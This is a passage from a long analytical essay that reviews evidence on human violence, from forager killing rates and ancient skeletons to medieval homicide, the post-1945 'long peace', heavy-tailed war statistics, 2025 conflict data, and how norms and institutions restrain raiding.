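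Nations are much newer than bands or clans. Singapore became independent in 1965, yet Singaporeans in the experiment by Romano and colleagues favoured compatriots by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 for the Japanese, whose state is more than a thousand years older. The experiment had fewer than 400 people from each country, so the difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that a group needs a long history before its members favour one another. Choi and Bowles also grant that teaching and experience can redirect parochialism or even override it.

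It is less clear whether the group can include everyone, as Whitehouse hopes. *Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism* (2023) reports experiments in six societies, including the United States and China. People who identified strongly with humanity were more generous and distinguished less between compatriots and foreigners. These people may already have been unusual, so the result does not show that anyone could learn to be like them. In Bowles's model, altruism spreads only because some groups lose wars to others, and a group that included all of humanity would have no rivals. But the participants in Halevy's experiment helped their own group without needing to beat the other one.

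There is therefore good evidence that people readily take sides, but which side they take can change, sometimes within one lifetime. Britain and Germany fought two world wars after their naval race, yet in 1955 West Germany joined NATO, the military alliance Britain had helped found in 1949. By then NATO's enemy was the Soviet Union, and both sides had nuclear weapons.

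## Killing rates from foragers to modern states

People change their loyalties too easily for alliances to show whether humans have become less dangerous to one another. Killing rates are a more direct measure, and researchers have estimated them for periods long before farming. The estimated rates neither stay constant across every kind of society, which a fixed drive would naturally explain, nor fall steadily for 10,000 years, which either natural selection or civilisation might explain.

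### Bones, field notes and court records

Skeletons are the only direct evidence of killing from before farming. An arrowhead lodged in a bone or a skull fracture that never began to heal suggests a violent death, while a healed fracture may come from a fight the person survived. But a knife in the stomach may leave no mark on bone, so skeletons give only a minimum for violent deaths. If one killing in three marked the bone, a cemetery where 2 per cent of skeletons have fatal wounds would come from a society where violence killed 6 per cent of people. Nobody knows the true fraction, and it must have varied with the weapons used.

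Accidental injuries distort the count in the other direction when they are mistaken for violence. To exclude them, archaeologists often count only skull injuries above the "hat-brim line", where a hat would sit. In Scientific American's *Ancient Skulls Reveal Shifts in Human Violence across Millennia*, the bioarchaeologist Linda Fibiger explains that falls tend to injure the eyes, nose and brow, while attackers have always aimed for the top of the head. The rule is imperfect. According to *The state reduces violence, though unevenly so*, about 18 per cent of Americans have had a brain injury, mostly without violence, which is similar to the share of people with skull injuries in many ancient cemeteries.

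Anthropologists who lived with foragers could ask who had died and how, so their figures are more precise, but they may not apply to the Stone Age. Thomson and Halstead list some of the problems in *How violent was the pre-agricultural world?*, a report for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). The figure for the Yaghan of Tierra del Fuego dates from when their population was collapsing from about 3,000 to 400. Lloyd Warner counted 100 war deaths among the Murngin of northern Australia over 20 years, felt sure he had missed some, and doubled the number. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, Frank Marlowe counted only killings by other Hadza, and the Hadza usually avoid conflict with their more powerful farming neighbours.

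Small populations also make killing rates hard to estimate. In a band of 50 people, one killing every 16 years amounts to 125 killings per 100,000 people per year, several times the rate in the most violent countries today. Most members would see only a few killings in their lives, and an anthropologist who stayed for two years would probably see none.

Court and coroners' records begin around 1300 in a few European countries. Historians calculate homicide rates by dividing the recorded killings by estimated populations, and the records leave out deaths in battle. Better medicine also lowers the homicide rate without making people less violent. In 2002 Anthony Harris and his colleagues estimated that with the medicine of 1960 the United States would have had 45,000 to 70,000 homicides a year in the late 1990s, instead of 15,000 to 20,000.

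Researchers also use two measures, the share of all deaths that are violent and the number of violent deaths per 100,000 people per year. Among foragers, about 3,000 people in 100,000 die each year, so 124 violent deaths would be about 4 per cent of the total. Worldwide today, about 800 in 100,000 die each year, so the same 124 would be about 15 per cent. The share of deaths therefore makes long-lived societies look more violent than they are.

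### Pinker's estimate and its critics

Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) estimates that violence caused about 15 per cent of deaths in prehistoric small-scale societies. He wanted to compare societies with and without states, so his sample included many farmers. The anthropologist Richard Lee, quoted in a footnote to Karnofsky's post on Cold Takes, examined 27 non-state societies in one of Pinker's tables. Twelve were farming societies in or near New Guinea, and Lee thought only five even remotely qualified as nomadic foragers.

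Thomson and Halstead looked only at people who did not farm. They collected data on 13,732 skeletons from before farming, but only 154 of these are more than 14,000 years old, and 52 per cent come from California. For living peoples, they used the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's list of 49 forager societies that he considered most like those of the late Pleistocene, but found usable figures on killing for only eight. In these eight, the median share of deaths caused by violence was 3.7 per cent, about a quarter of Pinker's estimate.

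| Population | Violent deaths per 100,000 people per year |
|---|---|
| Small-scale farmers, median | 595 |
| Eight forager societies, median | 124 |
| World, twentieth century | about 75 |
| World, 2000–2019 | below 10 |

The foragers' rate was about 1.7 times that of the twentieth century and more than 13 times that of 2000 to 2019. The first gap would have reversed if the twentieth century had had only foragers' medical care and this had doubled its violent deaths. Thomson and Halstead think it unclear whether the foragers or the twentieth century was more violent. Pinker reviewed their report and called it thorough and fair, though he disagreed with some of its conclusions.

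The eight societies also vary widely around the median, from 6.6 violent deaths per 100,000 in the most peaceful to 330 among the Murngin. Bowles attributed 21 per cent of Murngin deaths to violence, but Thomson and Halstead calculate that this would require the Murngin to live to about 63 on average, much longer than other foragers, and prefer 11 per cent. Halving this share would halve the cost of altruism that Bowles's formula allows for them.

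Thomson and Halstead attribute the higher rate among farmers mainly to war. Nomads have no stores or villages to defend, so a group that feels threatened can walk away. The anthropologist Paul Roscoe objects that ancient foragers, unlike today's, could use rich land, where they may have lived closer together and fought more. He describes ten foraging societies in the wetlands of New Guinea that lived on wild sago. They had more than six times the population density of typical nomads and were much more violent. But Marlowe calculated that even in rich, warm habitats a Pleistocene group would have ranged over about 175 square kilometres, too large an area for so few people to defend.

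Karnofsky could identify only three nomadic forager societies in a list of 30 non-state societies. Their median rate was 160 violent deaths per 100,000, compared with 420 for the whole list. He guesses, with low confidence, that violent death rates roughly doubled when people settled down. He is unconvinced that the first states then reduced them. Nearly all the states in Pinker's comparison date from after 1600, more than four thousand years after the first states. The one exception, central Mexico from 1419 to 1519, had a rate typical of societies without states.

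Researchers can also estimate prehistoric violence from other species. In 2016 José María Gómez and his colleagues compared how often more than a thousand species of mammal kill their own kind, and used the evolutionary tree to predict that killings would make up about 2 per cent of human deaths. This is far above the average for mammals, because primates tend to be violent. At the death rates of recent foragers, 2 per cent amounts to about 60 killings per 100,000 people per year, half the median in the table. Thomson and Halstead suspect that the difference arises because human fights are unusually likely to end in death, not because people fight more often or are more inclined to kill. They also point out that Gómez and his colleagues seem not to have allowed for humans' long lives, which raise the percentage of deaths that are killings for the same yearly killing rate.

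Such a prediction shows what is typical of a species' relatives, but it does not show that the species' genes compel it to behave the same way. In the eight forager societies, the share of deaths caused by killing ranged from under 1 per cent to about 11 per cent.

### Whether nomadic foragers went to war

Killing is much older than farming. In 2015 Nohemi Sala and her colleagues described a skull from Sima de los Huesos in Spain, about 430,000 years old, with two fractures apparently made by the same object. Archaeology Magazine's *Jaw Wound in 90,000-Year-Old Fossil Points to Violence Among Modern Humans* (2026) reports on a member of our species from Qafzeh Cave in Israel who lived between 92,000 and 145,000 years ago and survived for a time after a sharp blow to the jaw. But one injured person cannot show whether groups fought each other. The earliest clear evidence of war comes from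 Jebel Sahaba, a cemetery in Sudan from about 14,000 years ago, when people in some places were already becoming more settled.

Fry has long argued that war is a recent development. He and Patrik Söderberg examined accounts of killings in 21 nomadic forager societies. Of the 135 cases with clear information, 55 per cent involved one killer and one victim, and another 23 per cent involved several killers and one victim. They classified most of the cases as homicides and a minority as war.

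The anthropologist Luke Glowacki disagrees, partly because he defines war differently. *The controversial origins of war and peace* (Glowacki 2024) defines it as killing in which people act as part of a coalition, or with its support, against members of another group. War in this sense requires no commanders or fortifications, and one victim is enough. If three men ambushed and killed a man from a neighbouring group to avenge a brother, Glowacki would call it war, while other anthropologists might call it a feud or a murder. His definition lets biologists compare humans with chimpanzees and wolves, but it also means that more killings count as war.

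Glowacki adds that war could have influenced human evolution even if it was rare, just as predators can influence the evolution of a species they seldom catch, so low death rates among foragers do not show that war was unimportant. His opponents, whom he calls "shallow rooters", think war is a by-product of conditions such as crowding or new forms of social organisation, and that humans have no evolved adaptation for it.

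Both sides also cite apes as evidence. Chimpanzees raid and kill their neighbours. No one has reported bonobos killing members of other groups, although at one site about 35 per cent of encounters between bonobo groups involved physical aggression. Humans are equally related to both species, and the last common ancestor of all three lived six to nine million years ago, so Glowacki thinks neither ape is a reliable guide to early humans. He concludes that small-scale war and cooperation between groups both go back to the beginnings of *Homo sapiens* or earlier.

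Glowacki (2025) continued the dispute in *Robust evidence that mobile hunter-gatherers participated in war*, a reply to a new article by Fry. Australia provides some support for Glowacki. Almost everyone there lived by foraging until Europeans arrived, and the three Australian peoples in Thomson and Halstead's sample had the highest, second-highest and fourth-highest rates of violent death. But all three lived in the north, where they may have learned customs from one another, and anthropologists studied them well after contact with outsiders.

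Fry's view would weaken step 1, the claim that the drives evolved, for organised war. But anthropologists have still recorded killings over women and revenge among foragers, and experiments still show loyalty to one's own group. A capacity for war can also be dangerous without being an adaptation. Even if people invented war when they settled down, nearly all their descendants have since lived in settled societies.

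### Rises and falls over thousands of years

Karnofsky wrote that nobody really knew what happened to violent death rates between about 10,000 BCE and 1300 CE. Large collections of skeletons now cover part of that period. Baten, Benati and Sołtysiak (2023), in *Violence Trends in the Ancient Middle East between 12,000 and 400 BCE*, gathered data on 3,539 people aged 15 or older from seven countries. Of these, 323 (9.1 per cent) had weapon wounds or skull injuries above the hat-brim line. Injuries were uncommon until about 4500 BCE, then peaked between 4500 and 3300 BCE, when the first cities and proto-states appeared. They fell between 3300 and 1500 BCE as kingdoms acquired law codes, courts and officials, and rose again between 1500 and 400 BCE, during a period of drought, collapsing states and expanding empires.

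The first rise and fall are well supported, because they remain after the team adjusts for region, battle sites, royal tombs, drought and new weapons. The second rise is less certain, because only 65 of the skeletons date from 1550 to 1200 BCE. After adjusting for region, battle sites and royal tombs, the team finds that the Iron Age rate, from 1200 to 400 BCE, is well below the earlier peak and no higher than in the Early Bronze Age. The mix of places also changes over time, with Turkey supplying about 91 per cent of the Neolithic skeletons and none of the Iron Age ones.

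Baten and colleagues also found injuries in 18.6 per cent of skeletons from Iran but only 6.3 per cent of those from Mesopotamia. They suggest that Bronze Age kings partly redirected violence towards foreign enemies, since royal inscriptions describe campaigns along Mesopotamia's eastern borders. But nearly all the Iranian skeletons date from the two violent periods, which may explain part of the gap between the regions. It is still plausible that kings kept order at home and sent professional soldiers abroad, in which case many of those soldiers would have died far from the cemeteries that archaeologists later excavated.

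These findings do not fit easily with the idea that farming itself brought more killing. In the Middle East, injuries were about as uncommon among the first farmers as among the foragers before them, and stayed so for more than four thousand years. Baten and colleagues suggest that the population was still sparse enough for hostile groups to avoid each other. Early farmers in Europe seem to have been more violent, though not everywhere. *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe* (Fibiger, Ahlström and Smith, 2023) reports fatal skull injuries in 5 per cent of skeletons from Britain and 0.5 per cent of those from northern Spain. Crowding, customs or the quality of farmland could explain differences this large better than farming alone.

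*Broken Skulls and the State!*, a 2026 review by Eisner and Peng, reports skull injuries in roughly 10 to 25 per cent of adults in ancient Europe, the Andes, the Levant, North China and Mesoamerica, many of them healed. Injuries from around the time of death, which are better evidence of killing, appeared in only 1 to 3 per cent of ordinary burials. Even if these represent only a third of all killings, the share of people killed would be 3 to 9 per cent, still well below Pinker's 15 per cent.

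Eisner and Peng found no steady decline in violence. In the southern Andes, the lowest rates of skull injury come from settled communities without a state. Some of the highest rates anywhere come from civil wars and collapsing empires. They concluded that states can reduce violence under certain conditions but that "their mere presence does not guarantee pacification".

In Peru, rates of violence changed sharply within a few centuries. In the highlands of Nasca, the average number of skull injuries per person rose from 0.10 in one archaeological period to 0.80 in the next, according to *Leveraging Multi‐Isotope Systems to Investigate Conflict, Food Insecurity*. In the later period, from 1000 to 1450 CE, 38 per cent of people had skull fractures. Many women, children and older adults had been struck on the back of the head, probably while fleeing. Violence in the Andes seems to have declined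 after the Inca conquered the region in the fifteenth century.

On Peru's north coast, by contrast, Klaus (2026), in *Pax Lambayeque?*, found injuries from everyday violence in only 1.6 per cent of 1,659 people who lived there over more than 3,000 years. Neither rainfall nor floods clearly affected the rate. But between 550 and 1450 CE, elites there organised mass human sacrifices. Klaus proposes that the sacrifices in the Lambayeque Valley were made for political and religious reasons, not in response to hunger. If so, ordinary people could live in peace with their neighbours while their rulers planned mass killings. A low rate of everyday violence is therefore poor evidence that the powerful will restrain themselves.

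### Homicide in Europe since 1300

Written records allow closer comparisons. Manuel Eisner and his colleagues used coroners' inquests to estimate homicide rates in three fourteenth-century English cities. London and York had 20 to 30 killings a year per 100,000 people, while Oxford had 90 to 100. Oxford had only about 6,000 inhabitants, so its rate represents five or six deaths a year. A modest error in the estimated population would change that rate noticeably, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

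About three-quarters of the recorded killers and victims in Oxford were clerics, mostly students. The town was full of young men who lived far from their families and belonged to rival factions of northerners and southerners. As clerics, they could not be prosecuted in the ordinary courts, and the church courts were lenient. Arrest rates were lowest in Oxford and highest in London. The comparison cannot separate the effects of youth, faction and weak punishment, but it rules out a genetic explanation, because the students had come from the same country only a few years before.

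Across the parts of western Europe with early records, homicide fell from between 25 and 55 killings per 100,000 people around 1300 to about 1 today. This is the best-documented long decline in violence, and Frost and Harpending tried to explain it partly by executions. But homicide records leave out deaths in battle. Karnofsky roughly estimates that including them would raise Britain's rate by something like 50 per 100,000 in some periods, an increase larger than its highest homicide rates.

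### How quickly the rates changed

Some changes in killing rates took centuries, long enough for natural selection to have contributed, but others were far too fast. In the United States, the homicide rate doubled between the early 1960s and 1980, then fell by almost half between 1991 and 2000. In Frost and Harpending's bell-curve model, the doubling alone would require the average to shift by about 0.17 standard deviations in less than a generation, twice the shift per generation that they needed to explain the whole English decline. Most of the adults of 1980 were also alive in 1960, so their genes had not changed.

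Killing fell even faster in the Andaman Islands. Thomson and Halstead cite the anthropologist Alfred Radcliffe-Brown, who reported that the islanders committed no more murders after the British authorities hanged a man for murder. Feuds and raids had also largely disappeared by the time he studied them. The Andamanese figure in Thomson and Halstead's sample, the lowest of the eight as a share of deaths, may therefore reflect British rule more than forager life.

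These changes are consistent with an evolved disposition that responds to conditions. They are strong evidence against the idea that human nature fixes how often people kill, but they don't show whether the disposition itself has changed. Eisner's Oxford students and the Londoners of the same century may have been equally quick to anger, but the students may have been far more likely to go unpunished for acting on it.

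They also refine step 3, the claim that culture and institutions have not reliably overridden the drives. Institutions have often reduced killing several-fold, but some of the gains disappeared when states collapsed or went to war with each other. Average rates also hide the danger of large wars, because such wars are rare.

Thomson and Halstead cite estimates of about a one-in-ten chance of a war between great powers in the next 30 years, and note that such a war could be deadlier than either world war. If the world's population averages 9.5 billion over this century, a war that killed a billion people would add about 105 violent deaths per 100,000 people per year to the century's average. Even if every other year were as peaceful as 2000 to 2019, the twenty-first century would be almost as deadly as the median forager society.

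## War between states since 1945

Millions of people contribute to a homicide rate, so no single choice changes it much, but a few leaders decide whether a state goes to war, and one of their decisions can outweigh decades of peace. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard list of wars between states, which has 95 that began between 1823 and 2003. Half of these wars each killed 7,900 people or fewer in battle. The Second World War killed 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many. The long fall in homicide is therefore weak evidence that leaders will hold back, and war has to be tested separately.

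### The long peace and its explanations

In 1986 the historian John Lewis Gaddis used the phrase "long peace" for the four decades in which the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided all-out war, though he noted in the same passage that those decades had included a series of devastating limited wars. Those who count China as a great power at the time date the long peace from 1953, when American and Chinese troops stopped fighting each other in Korea, and others date it from 1945. According to *Has Global Violence Declined*, Pinker adds that no internationally recognised state has disappeared through conquest since 1945. Dozens of governments had recognised South Vietnam, so this claim requires treating its fall in 1975 as the end of a civil war.

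The most common explanation is nuclear deterrence, in which each side holds back because it expects a devastating reply. This fits the American and Soviet case well but fits India and Pakistan less well, since they fought in 1999 and 2025 when both had nuclear weapons, though the fighting stayed limited both times.

Leaders may also have learned from the Korean War, which came close to nuclear use. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, drawing on Cold War historians, argue in *After the Hemoclysm* that this war was the turning point. The North failed to take the South, and the American-led forces failed to take the North. Before the war, American planners had barely considered fighting for limited aims. Afterwards the United States and the Soviet Union built up huge arsenals and competed worldwide, but they knew better how to keep a war limited.

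Trade should make war more costly for both parties. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* re-examines an earlier study of trade, alliances and military disputes, using the same statistical model but replacing disputes with actual wars, and finds no detectable effect of either trade or alliances. Wars are so rare that the model could easily miss a real effect, but Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. Democracy is another possible explanation, because established democracies have hardly ever fought each other. It may explain the peace within western Europe, but it cannot explain why a democracy and a communist dictatorship did not fight.

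Governments wrote the norm against conquest into the United Nations Charter in 1945. A coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait within seven months of the 1990 annexation, but no coalition drove Russia out of Crimea after it annexed the peninsula in 2014. Eight years later, Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### Heavy tails

Critics reply that the long run without a giant war may need no explanation beyond luck, because war deaths have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme wars are rare but account for most of the deaths.

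The computer scientist Aaron Clauset fitted a simple rule of this kind to wars between states. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, found that among wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the share that reach size x is about

(x / 7,061)^−0.53

With every tenfold increase in size, then, wars become only about 3.4 times rarer. Out of 1,000 such wars, the rule gives roughly these numbers:

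| Battle deaths of at least | Number of wars |
|---|---|
| 7,000 | 1,000 |
| 70,000 | 295 |
| 700,000 | 87 |
| 7 million | 26 |
| 70 million | 8 |

If the death tolls of 1,000 wars between states followed a power law, the eight largest wars would probably kill more people than the other 992 together. Someone who lived through 20 of these wars would have a 59 per cent chance of seeing none that killed 7 million, and could easily conclude that such wars no longer happened. Clauset compares this to a country where people's heights follow a power law with the same average as Americans' real heights. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

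### Whether anything changed after the Second World War

Pasquale Cirillo, a statistician, and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader known for his books on rare events, went back much further. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) covers 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015 that each had more than 3,000 victims. Cirillo and Taleb fitted a distribution that statisticians use for extreme events to the 331 largest. It made very large wars so likely that the average number of victims appeared to be infinite. Since a war cannot kill more people than there are, they capped the distribution at the world's population. The estimated average for conflicts with at least 145,000 victims, scaled to the population of 2015, was then 37 million. The recorded conflicts of that size averaged only 18 million, which suggests that history so far has been milder than the underlying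 risk. However, the 37 million estimate depends on extending the curve to wars far larger than any that has happened.

Cirillo and Taleb found that conflicts with at least 5 million victims came 93 years apart on average. If such conflicts arrive at random at that rate, the chance of going 60 years without one is about 52 per cent. They concluded that the data are evidence neither for nor against a real change in how often these conflicts occur.

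Historians' death tolls for ancient wars are often little more than guesses, and the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China may have killed only a tenth of the 13 million usually cited. When Cirillo and Taleb repeatedly removed up to a tenth of the large conflicts at random, the tail of the distribution of deaths stayed about as heavy. Their list also includes civil wars and the killings under Stalin and Mao, so it doesn't test restraint between states alone.

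Clauset studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He called a war large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle, which put it in the top quarter. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, one every 6.2 years, and only five from 1940 to 2003, one every 12.8 years. To find out whether chance could produce such a lull, he kept the dates on which the wars began and gave each war a size drawn at random from the whole list. In 62 per cent of these simulated histories, there was a stretch of 64 years with five or fewer large wars.

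Clauset counted a quiet stretch anywhere in the simulated history, which is fair if people noticed the long peace first and looked for reasons afterwards. But anyone who thinks nuclear weapons changed the world has a reason to choose the starting date in advance, and the lull then looks less ordinary. With 24 large wars in 181 years, one would expect 8.5 in any particular 64 years. If they arrive at random, the chance of five or fewer is about 15 per cent, which is still too high to rule out luck.

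Clauset estimated that the long peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before anyone could tell it from chance by the usual statistical standard, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018). The wait would have been only a few decades shorter if there had been no large war after 2003, and Russia has since invaded Ukraine. Clauset grants that his result excludes only a dramatic change after 1945, and that with 95 wars his test has little statistical power.

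Spagat and colleagues think the problem is the list of 95 wars. For the nineteenth century it includes a war only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states, so it has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. This makes the past look too peaceful. They used a newer list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, including some civil wars. Before 1950 about 1.34 wars began each year. At that rate, 82 would have begun in the following 61 years. There were 49, and the probability of so few by chance is below one in 10,000.

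The evidence of a decline is weaker for larger wars. Wars that killed more than 4,178 soldiers also became rarer, with a probability of about 3 per cent that this was chance. But ten wars killed more than 100,000 soldiers in the 151 years to 1950, and four did in the 61 years after it, which is about one every 15 years in both periods. Fourteen wars are too few for a firm conclusion, and because the world's population has grown so much, the same rate of huge wars means a smaller risk for each person. Still, the decline is clearest for smaller wars, which matter least to the argument about power.

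The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a gloomier conclusion in *Only the Dead* (2019). He measured how often states used force against each other relative to their opportunities, leaving out pairs of countries too weak or too far apart to fight. He found that conflict did not decline during the Cold War, though it fell sharply when the Cold War ended. *Is War Less Deadly?* also describes the rate of war per opportunity as mostly stable over 200 years, except in the unusually peaceful early nineteenth century and the period of the world wars. Braumoeller also objected to using yearly death totals to track war. The Vietnam War killed about 50 percent more people in battle than the Korean War, but over many more years, so a chart of annual deaths makes it look less deadly.

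Pinker had discussed heavy tails in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, where he called a war with 100 million dead extremely unlikely but not "astronomically unlikely". In a 2012 reply to Taleb, he wrote that his book tried to explain a decline that had already happened and did not promise that it would continue. This answers the charge that he naively projected a trend into the future. But he also concedes that a real decline may not be dependable, and step 4, the prediction that people will not reliably restrain their use of new power, depends on that point.

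### Record conflicts and lower death rates

The most widely used count of current wars comes from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden. It recorded 65 conflicts in 2025 that involved at least one state, the most since its series begins in 1946, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP*. Eight were between states, up from four in 2024 and two in 2023. Bartlett (2026), in *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII*, lists them:

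- Russia and Ukraine
- Iran and Israel
- India and Pakistan
- Thailand and Cambodia
- Afghanistan and Pakistan
- Israel and Syria
- Israel and Yemen
- the United States and Britain against Yemen's Houthis

Published death totals for 2025 differ. Uppsala University gives about 244,600. The Peace Research Institute Oslo, which uses the same data, published two totals in its annual report (Rustad 2026, in *Conflict Trends*). The summary gives about 245,000, made up of 153,000 deaths in conflicts involving states, 14,500 in fights between other armed groups and 76,500 in attacks on civilians, which add up to 244,000. The abstract gives "more than 255,000" but repeats the figures of 14,500 and 76,500, which would leave about 164,000 for conflicts involving states. The lower total is almost certainly right, and the higher one is probably a slip or a leftover from a draft.

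Later revisions can be larger than this discrepancy. In 2025 PRIO, the Oslo institute, estimated that there were about 129,000 battle deaths in 2024. A year later Rustad ranked 2024 above 2025, which had 153,000, so the estimate for 2024 must have risen by at least 24,000.

Although the number of conflicts is at a record high, a person's risk of dying in one is far lower than around 1950. According to Our World in Data, wars killed about half a million people in some early post-war years, or 20 per 100,000 in a world of 2.5 billion. HumanProgress puts the peak at 23 per 100,000, in 1953. In 2025, 153,000 deaths in a population of 8.2 billion came to 1.9 per 100,000, less than a tenth of the peak. Adding attacks on civilians and fights between non-state groups raises the 2025 rate to 3, but the older series leaves those out.

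Many of the 65 conflicts are also small, since 25 deaths in a year are enough for one to count. Lincoln Daily News, citing the *Human Security Report*, reported that the average conflict in the 1950s killed nearly 10,000 people a year. In 2025 the average was about 2,400, or about 900 without the war in Ukraine, which killed 94,700. The number of pairs of states that could fight each other has also grown, from 1,770 among the United Nations' 60 members in 1950 to more than 18,500 among its 193 members now.

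Whether states have become more restrained depends on how war is measured. The death rate relative to world population is the right measure of how dangerous the world is, but a government's decision to attack its neighbour is no more restrained because the world's population has tripled. Clauset similarly points out that dividing by world population implies a war in Yemen should become more violent if Canada's population doubled. Measured by the number of decisions to use force, 2025 was the worst year in eight decades.

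The recent rise also weakens an earlier reassurance from Pinker. When the war in Syria pushed the death rate from 0.2 to 0.8 per 100,000, he called it a "small uptick", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why, despite the headlines, the world is a safer place*. The rate is now more than double 0.8. In absolute numbers, the 153,000 deaths of 2025 are close to the Cold War average of 180,000 a year, a figure from the political scientist Joshua Goldstein that the blog Isegoria quotes. Rustad adds that battle deaths in the past five years exceeded those of the previous twenty.

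### 2026 and the limits of deterrence

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Rustad treats the war as a continuation of the trend, and Bartlett reports that the Uppsala researchers expected 2026 to be no calmer than 2025. Their full count for 2026 is due in mid-2027.

The war did not break the long peace in the narrow sense, because Iran is not a great power and had no nuclear weapons. It fits a pattern since 1945 in which great powers have used force freely against weaker countries, as the Soviet Union did in Hungary and Afghanistan, the United States in Vietnam and Iraq, and Russia in Ukraine. They have been careful mainly with opponents who could destroy them. A government that expects annihilation in reply has nothing to gain by attacking, so much of the long peace may be due to prudence rather than self-restraint. That prudence would last only as long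 as the other side could strike back. Nuclear powers have also not used nuclear weapons since 1945 against countries that had none, which is better evidence of self-restraint.

Even prudent leaders may lose control of a war once it has begun. Clauset and colleagues studied yearly deaths in conflicts from 1946 to 2008 and found that fighting was about as likely to become ten times deadlier from one year to the next as ten times less deadly. Very large civil wars tended to become less deadly. The researchers found no sign of a similar tendency in wars between states, although only 18 of those in their data lasted longer than a year.

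Nuclear-armed states have clashed directly only a few times, including the border fighting between China and the Soviet Union in 1969, the war between India and Pakistan in 1999, and four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. All of these clashes stayed small, but if one such clash in ten became a nuclear war, there would still be about a two-in-three chance that four in a row did not.

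## How norms and institutions restrain people, and when they fail

A government that attacks its neighbour has no police to fear, but most people live under laws, customs and habits that keep them from doing many things they could gain from. Some of these restraints change what a person gains or loses by an act, and others change what people expect of one another or what they want. The difference affects how long a restraint lasts. A fine stops deterring people when nobody collects it, but people who don't want to steal will refrain even without one.

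### Bullies, feuds and the state

Nomadic foragers restrain bullies without police. In 1993 the anthropologist Christopher Boehm published a survey of 48 small-scale societies in which ordinary people deliberately stopped anyone from dominating them. They criticised and mocked overbearing men, ignored their orders, moved away from them and, as a last resort, killed them. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, people insult a successful hunter's catch however fat the animal is. One man told the anthropologist Richard Lee that this kept a young hunter from thinking of himself as a chief.

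Boehm calls the result a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the followers jointly dominate anyone who tries to lead by force. Levelling makes trying to dominate others less rewarding, but Boehm thinks the wish to dominate survives, and that people accept equality mainly because they would rather have no master than risk having one. Levelling also depends on everyone knowing everyone else, a few men being able to overpower any one man, and people being free to leave, conditions that large societies lack.

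Levelling does little to stop quarrels between families or groups. In *Honor in the Wild*, Windzio and Baier (2023) describe how people protect themselves by building a reputation for violent retaliation where no central power punishes attackers. This is especially common among herders, because thieves can drive their animals away. A man who ignores an insult may look like an easy victim, so trivial disputes turn deadly even among people who would prefer to be left alone.

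A state can break this pattern by claiming a monopoly of force, which means that only its agents may lawfully use violence. Punishing attackers makes attacking less rewarding. It also gives people less reason to strike first or avenge every slight, because they expect the state to punish anyone who attacks them.

Windzio and Baier tested whether fear of retaliation could restrain violence among more than 25,000 adolescents in over 1,300 school classes. Pupils who believed in violent retaliation tended to be more violent, but the link was weaker in classes where many others shared that belief, as one would expect if they deterred each other. However, the deterrent effect would have had to be unrealistically strong to bring violence in those classes down to the average. Teachers were always nearby, so the study is only a rough guide to places with no authority.

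*The evolution of peace* (Glowacki, 2024) collects many reports of raiding that fell sharply soon after small-scale societies came into contact with states. Force was only part of the reason. The Enga of New Guinea said they stopped fighting so as not to lose the salt and steel axes that the Australians brought. The Waorani of Ecuador had already wanted peace but couldn't trust each other to keep it, and earlier attempts to end feuds had often failed because hotheads ambushed the guests on their way home from a peace feast. After missionaries persuaded them that the killing could stop, one band gave up raiding within months.

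### Why one raider is enough

Glowacki argues that peace is difficult partly because raiders keep what they gain while their whole group faces the revenge. Where there is no central authority, a few young men can plan an ambush without telling anyone else, and they face little danger because they choose the time and the victim. If they succeed, they may gain status, livestock or captives. The victims' relatives seldom know exactly who attacked, so they take revenge on anyone from the raiders' group. Peace therefore requires nearly everyone to hold back, because one person can start a war.

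Small individual risks add up, as they did for the ten hypothetical governments with a catastrophic weapon. If 100 young men each have a 0.1 per cent chance of starting a raid in any year, the group will start one about every ten years. Peace therefore also requires a way to keep one raid from leading to more.

In Glowacki's account, groups restrain violence with norms, sanctions, leaders and mediators. A norm against raiding changes what outsiders expect, and punishing those who break it lets outsiders treat an attack as one man's offence instead of the group's policy. When about 150 young Daasanach men in Ethiopia planned an attack, the other age groups beat the youngest with sticks until they gave up the plan. Leaders can negotiate compensation for a death, and mediators can help both sides agree on the amount. Some groups even hand over their own people. An elder of the Arbore, also in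 Ethiopia, said his community had made peace by letting its enemies kill two of its members.

These methods often fail. On 21–23 August 2011, the Daasanach and their neighbours the Hamar buried weapons together at a meeting the Ethiopian government had organised. A week later, elders from each side hung fat from the other side's sheep around each other's necks and promised to punish anyone who broke the peace. On 17 September a Daasanach man shot a Hamar man dead at a watering hole both groups were using. The two groups stopped grazing their cattle together, and a week later five Hamar youths killed a young Daasanach herder in revenge. Glowacki also knew an elder whom aid organisations regarded as an advocate for peace, but who came home from peace meetings and urged attacks, and who died leading a raid.

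Glowacki warns that peaceful societies are not always restrained ones. The Semai of Malaysia are a standard example of a people without war, but stronger neighbours surround them, and one Semai man said the Semai would drive the Malays off their land if they had weapons. The Semai had no power to attack, so their peacefulness was not self-restraint. Glowacki adds that the loyalty, leadership and organisation that make lasting peace possible also make larger wars possible.

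Most of the thirty commentaries that accompanied his article were sympathetic. Hannes Rusch raised the most serious difficulty. Someone has to punish the raiders, taking a risk for everyone's benefit, but people in small-scale societies seem rarely to punish offences that did not harm them. Glowacki replied that researchers know very little about how early peacemakers solved this problem. The Daasanach age groups suggest one solution, since men have a reason to control their peers if a single raid damages the whole group's reputation.

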